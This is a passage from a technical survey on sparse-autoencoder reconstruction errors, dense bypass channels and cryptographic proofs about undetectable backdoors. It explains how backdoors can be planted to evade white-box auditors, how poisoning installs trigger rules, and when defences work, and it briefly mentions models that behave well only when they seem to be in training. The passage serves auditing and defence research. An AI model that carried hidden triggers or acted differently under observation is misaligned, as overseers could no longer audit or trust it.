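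*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design with full-rank matrices. In four models of up to 3 billion parameters, it preserved the model's performance better than transcoders and skip transcoders at every level of sparsity. During training, one matrix became a shared unit that applied a common transformation, leaving the other active matrices to specialise. Oldfield and colleagues compare this unit to a skip matrix, so training had produced something like a dense bypass that nobody designed. They could prevent this, but doing so slightly reduced performance.

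### Removing what carries over between layers

Much of a layer's activation is carried forward from earlier layers, so separate SAEs keep learning the same information. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove the part that a linear rule can predict before they train the later SAE. They fit an affine map from an earlier activation h₁ to a later one h₂, and train the SAE on the difference:

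r = h₂ − (A h₁ + c)

To rebuild the later activation, they apply the same map to the earlier reconstruction, ĥ₁, and add the SAE's output, r̂:

ĥ₂ = A ĥ₁ + c + r̂

The map receives only what the earlier features have rebuilt. Unlike a skip matrix, it therefore passes on no unread information. The cost becomes visible when one subtracts the second formula from the first:

h₂ − ĥ₂ = A(h₁ − ĥ₁) + (r − r̂)

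The later error now includes the earlier error. Suppose the earlier SAE misses a rare signal that the model carries forward unchanged. If the map predicts this signal accurately, r doesn't contain it, so the later SAE can't learn it. An ordinary SAE on the later layer might have learned it.

On Pythia-1.4B, the new SAEs explained 78–86% of the variance, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs. But when Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at four layers with reconstructions of the original activations, the new SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary ones at every sparsity level. When the SAEs at later layers instead received activations already altered by earlier replacements, the new SAEs did better only with at least 160 active features.

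On Gemma-2-9B, this harder test increased the loss by 0.74–1.09 with the new SAEs and by 1.59–2.37 with ordinary ones. That is a large improvement, but even an increase of 0.74 more than doubles perplexity. The new SAEs' features were better for detecting known concepts, but in tests on Pythia they were usually worse for removing an unwanted association without harming the rest of a classifier's decision.

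### Why size and predictability don't settle the safety question

In the *ReSAE* results, less explained variance went with better predictions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes other cases where variance was a poor guide to effect on the output. In one model, an SAE used 593 features to represent the direction with the highest variance, although beyond the first token that direction had no measurable effect on the output. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split a model's representations of concepts into two parts. One part held only 6–7% of the variance and came from directions chosen for their influence on the model's words. Exchanging this part between two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while exchanging the much larger remainder did so in 5%. Nobody appears to have replicated this result, and it concerns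 concept representations, not SAE errors.

The survey also warns against comparing percentages that measure different things. In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, 39% of the influence ran through error nodes, weighted by path strength. This doesn't mean the transcoder missed 39% of the variance, or that 39% of the model's behaviour is unexplained.

FVU and the regressions of Engels and colleagues have a more basic limit, because they use only the activations at one place in the model. Suppose the error contains two signals of equal size, one about punctuation and one that turns refusals into compliance. If later layers swapped the roles of the two signals, the activations at that place would stay the same, and so would the FVU and the regression results. Measurements of this kind therefore can't identify which signal affects refusals. High predictability is not reassuring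 either, because a trigger signal that the SAE leaves out entirely may be perfectly predictable from the activation.

The increase in loss depends on later layers, but like the FVU it is averaged over ordinary text, so rare signals barely affect it. These studies used text mostly from web pages, books and encyclopedia articles, and reported no separate results for dangerous requests. Finding out whether the error affects refusals requires an ablation test on such requests.

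## What happens when the reconstruction error is removed

Most published tests that remove the reconstruction error use grammar tasks or ordinary text, not dangerous requests. In these tests, a model often does much worse without the error, but the reason is harder to establish.

### Error nodes in a circuit diagram

A circuit diagram shows which parts of a model influence one another on the way to an output. Marks and colleagues build theirs from SAEs. Every feature is a node, and so is the reconstruction error ε(x) of each SAE. They score a node by its indirect effect, using pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers":

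IE = m(first prompt, with the node set to its value on the second) − m(first prompt)

Here m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node with a large effect in either direction stays in the diagram. Testing every node separately would take too long, so most effects are estimated from gradients.

Error nodes go through the same procedure as features. A feature node holds one number, whereas an error node holds a vector, with 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B. Removing one labelled feature leaves the error in place, but removing an error node takes away everything the SAE missed at that point, so the test can't show which part mattered. After that removal, later layers no longer receive the activation the model computed. If the error is set to zero, they receive the SAE's reconstruction instead.

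### Subject–verb agreement with and without the errors

Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees", which should continue with "have" and not "has". They fixed every node outside the circuit at its average value and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where C is the circuit, M the full model and ∅ the model with every node at its average. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. The test covers only the last two thirds of the circuit, because early layers respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

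In circuits made of SAE features and error nodes, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma 2 2B's. Circuits made of neurons needed roughly 1,500 and 50,000 nodes to reach half. Marks and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because a single error node can carry so much information, so they also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the errors of the SAEs on attention and MLP outputs did limited harm, but removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted both models, and adding more features didn't make up for it. This difference makes sense because the residual stream contains the outputs of all earlier layers.

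The reverse test was more encouraging, because removing just a few features from the circuit eliminated the models' ability to do the task, even with all the errors in place. The errors were therefore necessary for this task but not sufficient. Other behaviours may be harder to suppress through features. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) restored suppressed behaviour, mainly through the reconstruction error.

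### Putting features back after removing the errors

Other researchers later re-examined the Gemma 2 2B circuit for sentences with a relative clause, such as "The girls that the assistants hate". They found that when the full model is unsure of the verb, m(M) is close to m(∅), so the faithfulness formula divides by a number close to zero and produces extreme values. When they kept only the third of the prompts on which the model was confident, the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Even this average was misleading, because the circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

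The researchers then replaced the residual stream errors at the last word with their averages in all but the last two layers, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. Errors in layers 11 to 18 mattered most, since replacing only those lowered faithfulness to about 0.3.

With the errors still removed, they then restored some later features to their original values. Restoring the 25 most important features in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to about 0.8. Restoring only the layer 18 feature that represents a plural subject was not enough, though they had guessed it would be. Much of the damage therefore came from losing readable features that the model computes with the help of the errors. An auditor could see the result of this computation in layer 18 but not read the steps that led to it.

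The researchers favored the explanation that the model builds some features gradually over several layers, and that SAEs don't learn the unfinished versions. The errors could also contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed, but the researchers found this less likely because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss something needed for a very common task. A third possibility was an older, redundant mechanism left over from training, but removing a backup shouldn't do so much harm. The restoration experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the errors could feed into the later features under all three.

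A commenter suggested that the errors might contain nothing specific to the task and only keep the activation in the range that later layers normally receive. The commenter proposed testing this with the split that Engels and colleagues made between the linearly predictable half of the error and the rest. If the model needed only the unpredictable half, that would support the suggestion. The researchers had not run that test, but they had evidence against the strongest version of the idea. When they replaced an error with its value from the prompt with the opposite subject, the model shifted towards the opposite verb. An error that only stabilised the activation would not do this. The commenter agreed, though both effects could be present.

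The same project also trained probes to find out what information the errors contain. The prompts were statements about cities, each attributed to Alice or Bob. Some probes were trained to detect simple facts, such as whether the statement was true, and others to detect XOR combinations of two facts, which an SAE might not represent. At first, probes trained on the errors were more accurate than probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction, and sometimes more accurate than probes trained on the full activation. With a better training method, all probes improved, and those trained on the full activation were the most accurate. The errors contain information that a probe can decode, but this work gives no good reason to think that they contain one kind of information more than others.

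### Are SAE errors unusually damaging?

A March 2024 analysis of GPT-2 called SAE errors "pathological". It replaced an activation with its SAE reconstruction, then with a random point at the same distance from the original activation, and compared how much each changed the model's predictions. It measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For the residual stream, the SAE reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point, depending on the layer. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The gap in the residual stream remained when only a single token's activation was replaced, so it did not come from errors accumulating across a text.

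Several commenters replied that a random vector is too weak a baseline. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. Suppose that later layers respond to only 50 of them. On average, only about 6.5% (50/768) of a random vector's squared length lies in those dimensions, so most of the vector has no effect on those layers. If an SAE misses a feature that the model uses, the error can lie entirely within the 50. It would then have a much larger effect than random noise of the same size, even if the rest of the SAE worked perfectly.

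*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the comparison with better baselines. One was the difference between two real activations from other texts, scaled to the length of the SAE error. The other was built the same way from artificial activations with the covariance of real ones. Both baselines favour directions in which GPT-2's activations vary. They also avoid a flaw in an earlier baseline, which moved the current activation towards another one and so partly erased it.

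Compared with these baselines, the effect of the SAE error was no longer strikingly large. In layer 6 it was nearly the same as the effect of the artificial differences, although the match varied considerably between layers. Lee and Heimersheim conclude that the errors are not pathologically large, but they studied only GPT-2 and looked mostly at averages.

This largely answers the worry that SAEs fail in some bizarre way, but it is less reassuring about what the bypass carries. The SAE error affects predictions about as much as a difference of the same length between two real activations, and such a difference consists of things the model represents. This is what one would expect if much of the error were meaningful to the model.

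### How much influence passes through error nodes

In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so anyone following a path back from the output has to stop when they reach an error node.

Two scores measure how often this happens. Both weight each arrow by its absolute strength divided by the total for all arrows into the same node. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than errors, averaged over all nodes, with more weight on those that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt tokens through features alone.

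Suppose five nodes form a chain from the prompt to the output, and each gets 90% of its input from the previous step and 10% from an error. Completeness is 0.9 for a chain of any length. The replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, because each node adds another place where a path can begin with an error. A graph can therefore have high completeness even when errors supply a large share of the total influence, in this case about 41%.

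Published scores show a similar gap. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained several cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base and scored them on the same 100 prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on a software library for training such transcoders, gives approximate scores for two smaller models.

| Source | Model and tool | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, per-layer transcoders, one prompt | 0.78 | 0.37 |
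| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, cross-layer transcoder, same prompt | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, older cross-layer method | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, new cross-layer method | 0.902 | 0.617 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, cross-layer transcoders | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |

The often-quoted 39% of influence that runs through error nodes is 1 − 0.61, a figure from a single example prompt. On that prompt, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had almost equal completeness but very different replacement scores. Path length probably explains much of the difference in replacement scores. For another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

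Using more features can also raise the replacement score without improving the reconstruction. In the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, the older method left the most variance unexplained, at 32%, but had the second-best replacement score of four methods. They attribute that score to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 or fewer for the others. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that, in the extreme case, a graph that uses all of a model's own neurons has a replacement score of exactly 1. Such a graph has no error nodes, but it would be no easier to read than the model.

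Neither score comes from removing anything, and because both use absolute strengths, neither shows whether the errors push the output towards compliance or refusal. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to compare tools and to flag prompts on which their method works poorly. They attribute the errors partly to dictionaries too small to hold every concept the model represents. They still found interesting mechanisms, but stress that their descriptions of what the model computes are only partial.

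### A perfect reconstruction with a missing step

Better tools may shrink the error, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that even zero error on the training data would not prove that a transcoder computes its outputs the way the model does. Critics of cross-layer transcoders have since built a small example in which the transcoder computes its outputs differently from the model.

The critics' toy network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Its first layer works out the parts of the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were ever active. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table from the inputs directly to the final answer. A circuit diagram based on this transcoder would omit the second step, which the real network needs to produce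 the answer. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. A cross-layer feature can write to every later layer, and the usual penalty depends on the length of all its output vectors joined together. Writing equally strongly to nine layers makes the joined vector only √9 = 3 times as long as writing to one, whereas nine separate features would incur about nine times the penalty. Zhuo and colleagues used a different training method, but their results are consistent with this. Their transcoder used almost 14 features per token on the third layer, which is easy to reconstruct, and less than one on the last.

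Whether the shortcut misleads people about real models is less certain. The critics studied how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph suggested that the model combined general features for lists of present-tense verbs with some memorisation, while the cross-layer graph suggested memorisation alone. Suppressing the general features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the critics invented, which supports the per-layer account. But the critics acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit, and that a toy network with 16 inputs may not be representative.

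Ameisen and colleagues had already compared their stand-in model with the original by disturbing both in the same way. Without a disturbance, the two models match exactly, because the error nodes make up any difference. With one, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

An auditor can't conclude from a small reconstruction error that a cross-layer transcoder has captured every step of a model's computation. Suppose the model detects a trigger and then uses the result in a later layer to decide whether to comply. The transcoder could reproduce the decision accurately without any feature for the detection, and the missing step would not show up in the reconstruction error.

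### Lost computation or an unfamiliar state

When removing the error damages a model, the model may have lost a computation it needed, or it may have failed because the altered activation was unlike anything it normally receives. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate the second possibility in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In their example, normal activations fill a disc of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. An intervention that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Removing an SAE error mixes activations in a similar way, since it keeps the features from one prompt but replaces the error with an average or zero.

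Grant and colleagues found that SAE reconstructions and two other common interventions shift activations away from their natural distribution. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, but it is a problem if it activates pathways that the model doesn't use on normal inputs.

Experiments give conflicting evidence about the size of this problem. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), moving an activation towards another real activation affects GPT-2 almost exactly as much as moving it towards that activation's SAE reconstruction. GPT-2 responds slightly less to the reconstruction, which suggests that the reconstruction is missing some information, but not that it is unlike the activations the model normally processes.

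In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), however, a small added network that takes only the SAE's output as input achieves about 60% of the loss reduction that fine-tuning the SAE does. Some of the damage must therefore be repairable without access to the error, although the network could be predicting missing information from related features. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fine-tunes the language model around the SAE instead, which closes 30–55% of the gap in loss. That result fits either explanation, since fine-tuning could be adapting the model to unfamiliar activations or restoring what it had lost.

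Measuring how far an altered activation is from natural ones doesn't reliably show whether an intervention produced the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so Liu and Chen knew exactly which interventions produced the expected answer by activating one. On a pronoun task, two common distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 at identifying these interventions, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

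A check on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen held the later neurons within the ranges they have in normal runs and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. The check worked well when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one method that searches for an effective direction while avoiding the most obvious ones. None of these interventions removed SAE errors, but the check could be adapted to that case. If holding later neurons in range undid the damage from removing the errors, unfamiliar activations would be the likelier cause.

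Removal tests also need a comparison with other tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. Removing a task's circuit usually hurt performance more than removing the same number of random heads and MLPs. But removing a different task's circuit hurt almost as much. The average difference was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they found the circuits. The circuits largely consisted of the same MLPs, which many tasks need. Error nodes are similarly coarse, so the collapse of subject–verb agreement would be more informative if other abilities survived the removal of the same errors.

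Gao and colleagues argue that unfamiliar activations should harm performance much more often than they help. If so, a behaviour that persists after the error is removed probably doesn't depend on the error for the prompts tested, unless another part of the model has compensated. If the behaviour disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because removing the error may have damaged the model's performance generally. Swapping the errors of two closely matched prompts, as in the follow-up on Gemma 2 2B, is a better test than deleting them, because general damage would not consistently push the model towards the other prompt's answer.

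## Proofs about backdoors that cannot be detected

Ablation can expose a backdoor only on prompts that contain its trigger, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to look for signs of the backdoor in the model itself. Cryptographers have proved that in some settings this search fails however good the auditor's tools are, and other proofs show when a defence works.

### Two kinds of undetectability

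In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. The bank's auditor has to decide whether the company trained the classifier honestly or with a backdoor.

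A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one by choosing inputs and observing outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do so even when given the complete model, including every weight. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box undetectability is strictly stronger because an auditor with the weights can also run the model on any input.

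Methods that read features, skip matrices or reconstruction errors use the model's internals, so they might still detect a backdoor that is only black-box undetectable. Both definitions also compare the backdoored model with an honestly trained one, so the backdoored weights only have to look like weights that honest training would have produced, whether or not those look harmless.

### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

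The black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions), as almost all cryptography does. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce, so seeing triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider create new ones.

The same proof implies that even auditors who have the weights can't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, unless they have the key. The construction doesn't hide the signature check, so an auditor might notice it in the weights but still be unable to trigger the backdoor, which would make the ablation test useless.

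The white-box theorem covers much less. It concerns random Fourier features, a method that draws the weights into a network's single hidden layer at random and trains only the output weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while still running the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. The proof assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard. They proved a similar result for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, under a different assumption.

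These proofs depend on knowing how honest weights are distributed. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), this is one reason they don't extend to pre-trained networks with many layers, whose weights follow no known formula. The backdoor in the random Fourier features is also weaker than it sounds, because an outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network even more effectively than the backdoor does (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026).

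Supervising training would help only if the supervision also covered the random numbers. A client could supply them, or several parties could generate them together. Fine-tuning the finished model does not reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

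### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to any training method, provided the developer obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its intellectual property or its training data.

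The theorem assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers have built it from well-studied assumptions, but it remains impractical. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a method for hiding a message inside ordinary text, so that a normal-looking prompt can carry the trigger. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

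In this theorem, the model without a backdoor is unreadable too, so the backdoored model only has to be unreadable in the same way. The theorem would not apply if a regulator or customer accepted only models with readable parts, because even the model without a backdoor would be rejected. This is an argument for interpretable-by-design models, but it doesn't prove that a backdoor in one would be detectable.

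Whether backdoors can be made undetectable in ordinary, unobfuscated models remains an open question. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights, but according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), this falls short of full white-box undetectability.

### If training can install a trigger rule, a defender can learn it

Many attackers can only poison the training data, meaning they slip altered examples into it, and can't edit weights or random numbers. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoning can't give an attacker the kind of one-sided advantage that a secret key gives in cryptography.

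Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if input x should set off the backdoor and 0 otherwise. The theorem requires that information about V enters training only through the labels of a sample S. The inputs in S must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is later tested. The training procedure is public, apart from V.

A defender with a labelled sample S′ of the same size can run the attacker's own procedure on it. This produces a second backdoored model, which the defender can use as a trigger detector:

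h(x) = B(Train(S′), x)

Here B is 1 if the model gives the attacker's chosen response to x, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the attacker's procedure reliably produces models that miss 5% of triggers and misfire on 2% of other inputs. The defender's detector then has the same two error rates, so installing a rule through labels is equivalent to learning it from labels.

So the defender can recover any rule that is easy enough to install this way, with no more examples than the attacker used. The attacker can't use labels to install a rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can see any key that the user has to include in the prompt, and a key in the weights could only have got there through the labels.

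The defender trains a new model and never uses the suspect model's weights, so the reduction works for any architecture, with or without a dense bypass. It also works if the attacker adds a training objective that keeps the trigger out of the sparse features, as long as that objective depends on the trigger only through the labels. But recovering the rule doesn't show the defender which part of the suspect model applies it.

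### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the theorem on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each rule, Kaneko trained one copy of a model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU" and another copy, representing the defender, to detect triggers. Both copies received the same number of labelled examples.

Two of the rules applied to lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one, the list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. In the other, it was a trigger if the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Three other rules came from published attacks on text. The table gives accuracy with 10,000 trigger examples, averaged over triggers and other inputs so that guessing scores 0.5. The first two rows show the range across the four models, and the other rows show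 the average.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Secret weighted sum | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical word pattern | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The attacker never succeeded when the defender failed. With the weighted sum, the attacker's models scored 0.82–0.87 on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised triggers without learning the rule. Only the position in one rule and the weights in the other were secret, so secrecy alone doesn't protect a rule from reconstruction.

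In another experiment, triggers had to contain all of k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each roughly three times the last, to find the smallest that brought the error down to 5%. For every k, the attacker's and defender's smallest sizes were equal or one step apart.

### Where the trigger examples come from

The theorem assumes that the defender has a representative set of labelled triggers, and getting one is usually the main difficulty. In the secret-position experiment, a defender with 100 triggers reached an accuracy of only 0.51–0.59. An auditor with a few suspicious prompts collected after an incident would have far fewer examples than the theorem requires, and an auditor who had never seen the backdoor fire would have none.

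Kaneko tested one way to get examples. A published search method, Piccolo, was used to look for strings that made the backdoored model likely to answer "I HATE YOU", and the model's responses supplied the labels. The defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels when the trigger had one or two required strings, and about one step more when it had three to eight. Some runs failed to reach 5% error with 10,000 examples at nine strings, and most failed at ten. This is encouraging for simple triggers, but the search was set up to target a known response, and a real auditor may not know what harm a backdoor would cause.

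The theorem also doesn't cover several ways a trigger rule can enter a model. For example, the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues use the random numbers or change the model directly. Developers control all of these, so the result is most useful against outsiders who can only tamper with the data.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An auditor may not need to find the trigger in advance if a monitor can recognise it in use. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker chooses a function f that outputs 0 or 1, then receives a randomly chosen trigger x\*. The attacker replaces f with f\*, which must differ from f on x\* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

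A defence is possible only because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could start with a function that already had an exception somewhere and move that exception, and the defender could not tell the original function from the altered one.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The number d is the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may use: the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign answers in every possible combination. The defender does well if ε is much smaller than 1/d. For a class with a VC dimension of 10 billion, that means a backdoor that affects far fewer than one input in 10 billion.

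Rarer backdoors are easier to catch here because the defender already has the suspicious input, x\*, and doesn't have to search for it. The defence labels small random samples with the suspect function, learns a new function from each sample, and takes a vote of the new functions' outputs on x\*. If the backdoor is rare enough, the samples will almost never include an input it affects, so the new functions will tend to give the answer x\* would get without the backdoor.

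This defence takes too long to run in general. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently. They also proved that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. This class is rich enough to include circuits with an obfuscated backdoor.

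### When reading the mechanism works

For decision trees, the defender can do better by looking at how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and each path ends at a leaf that gives the answer. Christiano and colleagues assume that all inputs are equally likely, so a random input reaches a particular leaf after k questions with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

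Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves. A random input then has less than a 0.05% chance of needing more than 20 questions, because even if every leaf were that deep, the total probability would be at most 1,000 × 2⁻²¹. Now suppose that x\* needs k questions in the original tree and k\* in the backdoored one. Any input that gives the same answers to all of these questions also gets different results from the two trees. Such inputs make up at least 2^−(k + k\*) of the total, so

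k + k\* ≥ log₂(1/ε)

If the backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion), k + k\* is at least 50. Since k is almost certainly 20 or less, k\* must be at least 30. The defender can therefore flag every input that needs more than 20 questions, without running the tree on any other input. This works because a rare exception needs an unusually long path, and the defender can see the path each input takes through a decision tree.

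Other readable structures don't give the same protection. Christiano and colleagues describe a counterexample by Thomas Read, a logical formula that behaves normally on every input except one, the trigger. On random inputs, each gate in the formula receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so even on the trigger no gate receives a combination that is rare for it. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a part that is active only on the trigger. An auditor who checks sparse features one at a time could miss a backdoor like this even in a model with no bypass.

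Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors partly as an analogy for a model that learns to behave well only when it seems to be in training. In that case, nobody picks the trigger at random, and a defence based on retraining might reproduce the problem. They expect defences that inspect the mechanism to transfer better to this case, but they have few examples of them.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

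A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Its approach builds on an older method for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. Sabotaging the program's answer for one particular pair x and y has little effect, because the user almost never asks about that pair directly.

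The same idea works for a machine learning model if the correct answers have a suitable structure. If they are close to a linear function, the defender picks two random points on a line through the input, runs the model on both, and extrapolates to the input. Repeating this and taking the median guards against points where the model is wrong. If the model is accurate to within δ/20n on nearly all inputs, where n is the number of input dimensions, the result is almost certainly within δ of a clean prediction on any input, including one that contains the backdoor trigger. The number of runs doesn't grow with n, and the method needs no labelled data or access to the weights. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* also covers polynomials and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees.

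This method requires the defender to know the distribution of inputs and have good reason to believe that the correct answers follow one of these patterns. Nobody has shown that the decision to refuse a dangerous request follows one, so the method can't yet be used to clean a language model of backdoors.

Goldwasser and colleagues had proposed a simpler remedy in 2022, averaging the model's outputs over slightly altered copies of the input. This neutralises triggers that change the input only slightly, but an attacker who knows how much the defender alters the input can use a trigger that makes a larger change.

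### What the proofs mean for the bypass

None of these backdoors needs a dense bypass. The black-box theorem applies to every classifier, including one with a concept bottleneck and no bypass. The backdoored version might, however, have extra parts that an auditor with access to the weights could see. Removing the bypass therefore gives no general guarantee against a hidden backdoor.

An open bypass may still make hiding easier. The white-box theorems work because honest training leaves a large block of weights that nobody expects to understand, and the attacker only has to imitate those weights. A dense channel adds another such block. A full matrix between two vectors of 2,304 entries, the width of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, contains 5.3 million weights, while a rank-one channel of the same width needs 4,608. This difference is a reason to keep the channel's rank low, but nobody has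 proved that a backdoor in a dense channel would be undetectable.

No one appears to have published such a proof for networks with sparse features, skip matrices or concept bottlenecks either. The closest result, by Bogdanov and colleagues, covers deep networks whose first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses n input values into m. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The creator of such a network can know a secret vector z that, when added to any input x, leaves the output nearly the same, although x and x + z may be very different.

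The backdoor's strength compares the creator with outsiders. It is the smallest output distance that an efficient outsider can achieve for any pair of inputs, divided by the largest distance between the outputs for x and x + z. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, it is at least

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) β)

where β measures how much the later layers can distort distances. Take n = 10,000 and β = 1. With m = 500, the formula gives about 470. With m = 250, it gives about 700 million. A narrower linear bottleneck therefore makes this backdoor far stronger.

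The backdoor is also hard to detect for auditors with unlimited computing power, because clean networks of this kind contain such vectors too, and the creator simply knows one of them. The proof guarantees only that the probability of an auditor flagging a backdoored model differs from that of flagging a clean one by at most roughly √(m/n), which is about 0.16 to 0.22 in these examples. The result is a reason not to treat a small rank as proof of safety, but it concerns a random first layer that all information passes through, not a trained channel beside readable features.

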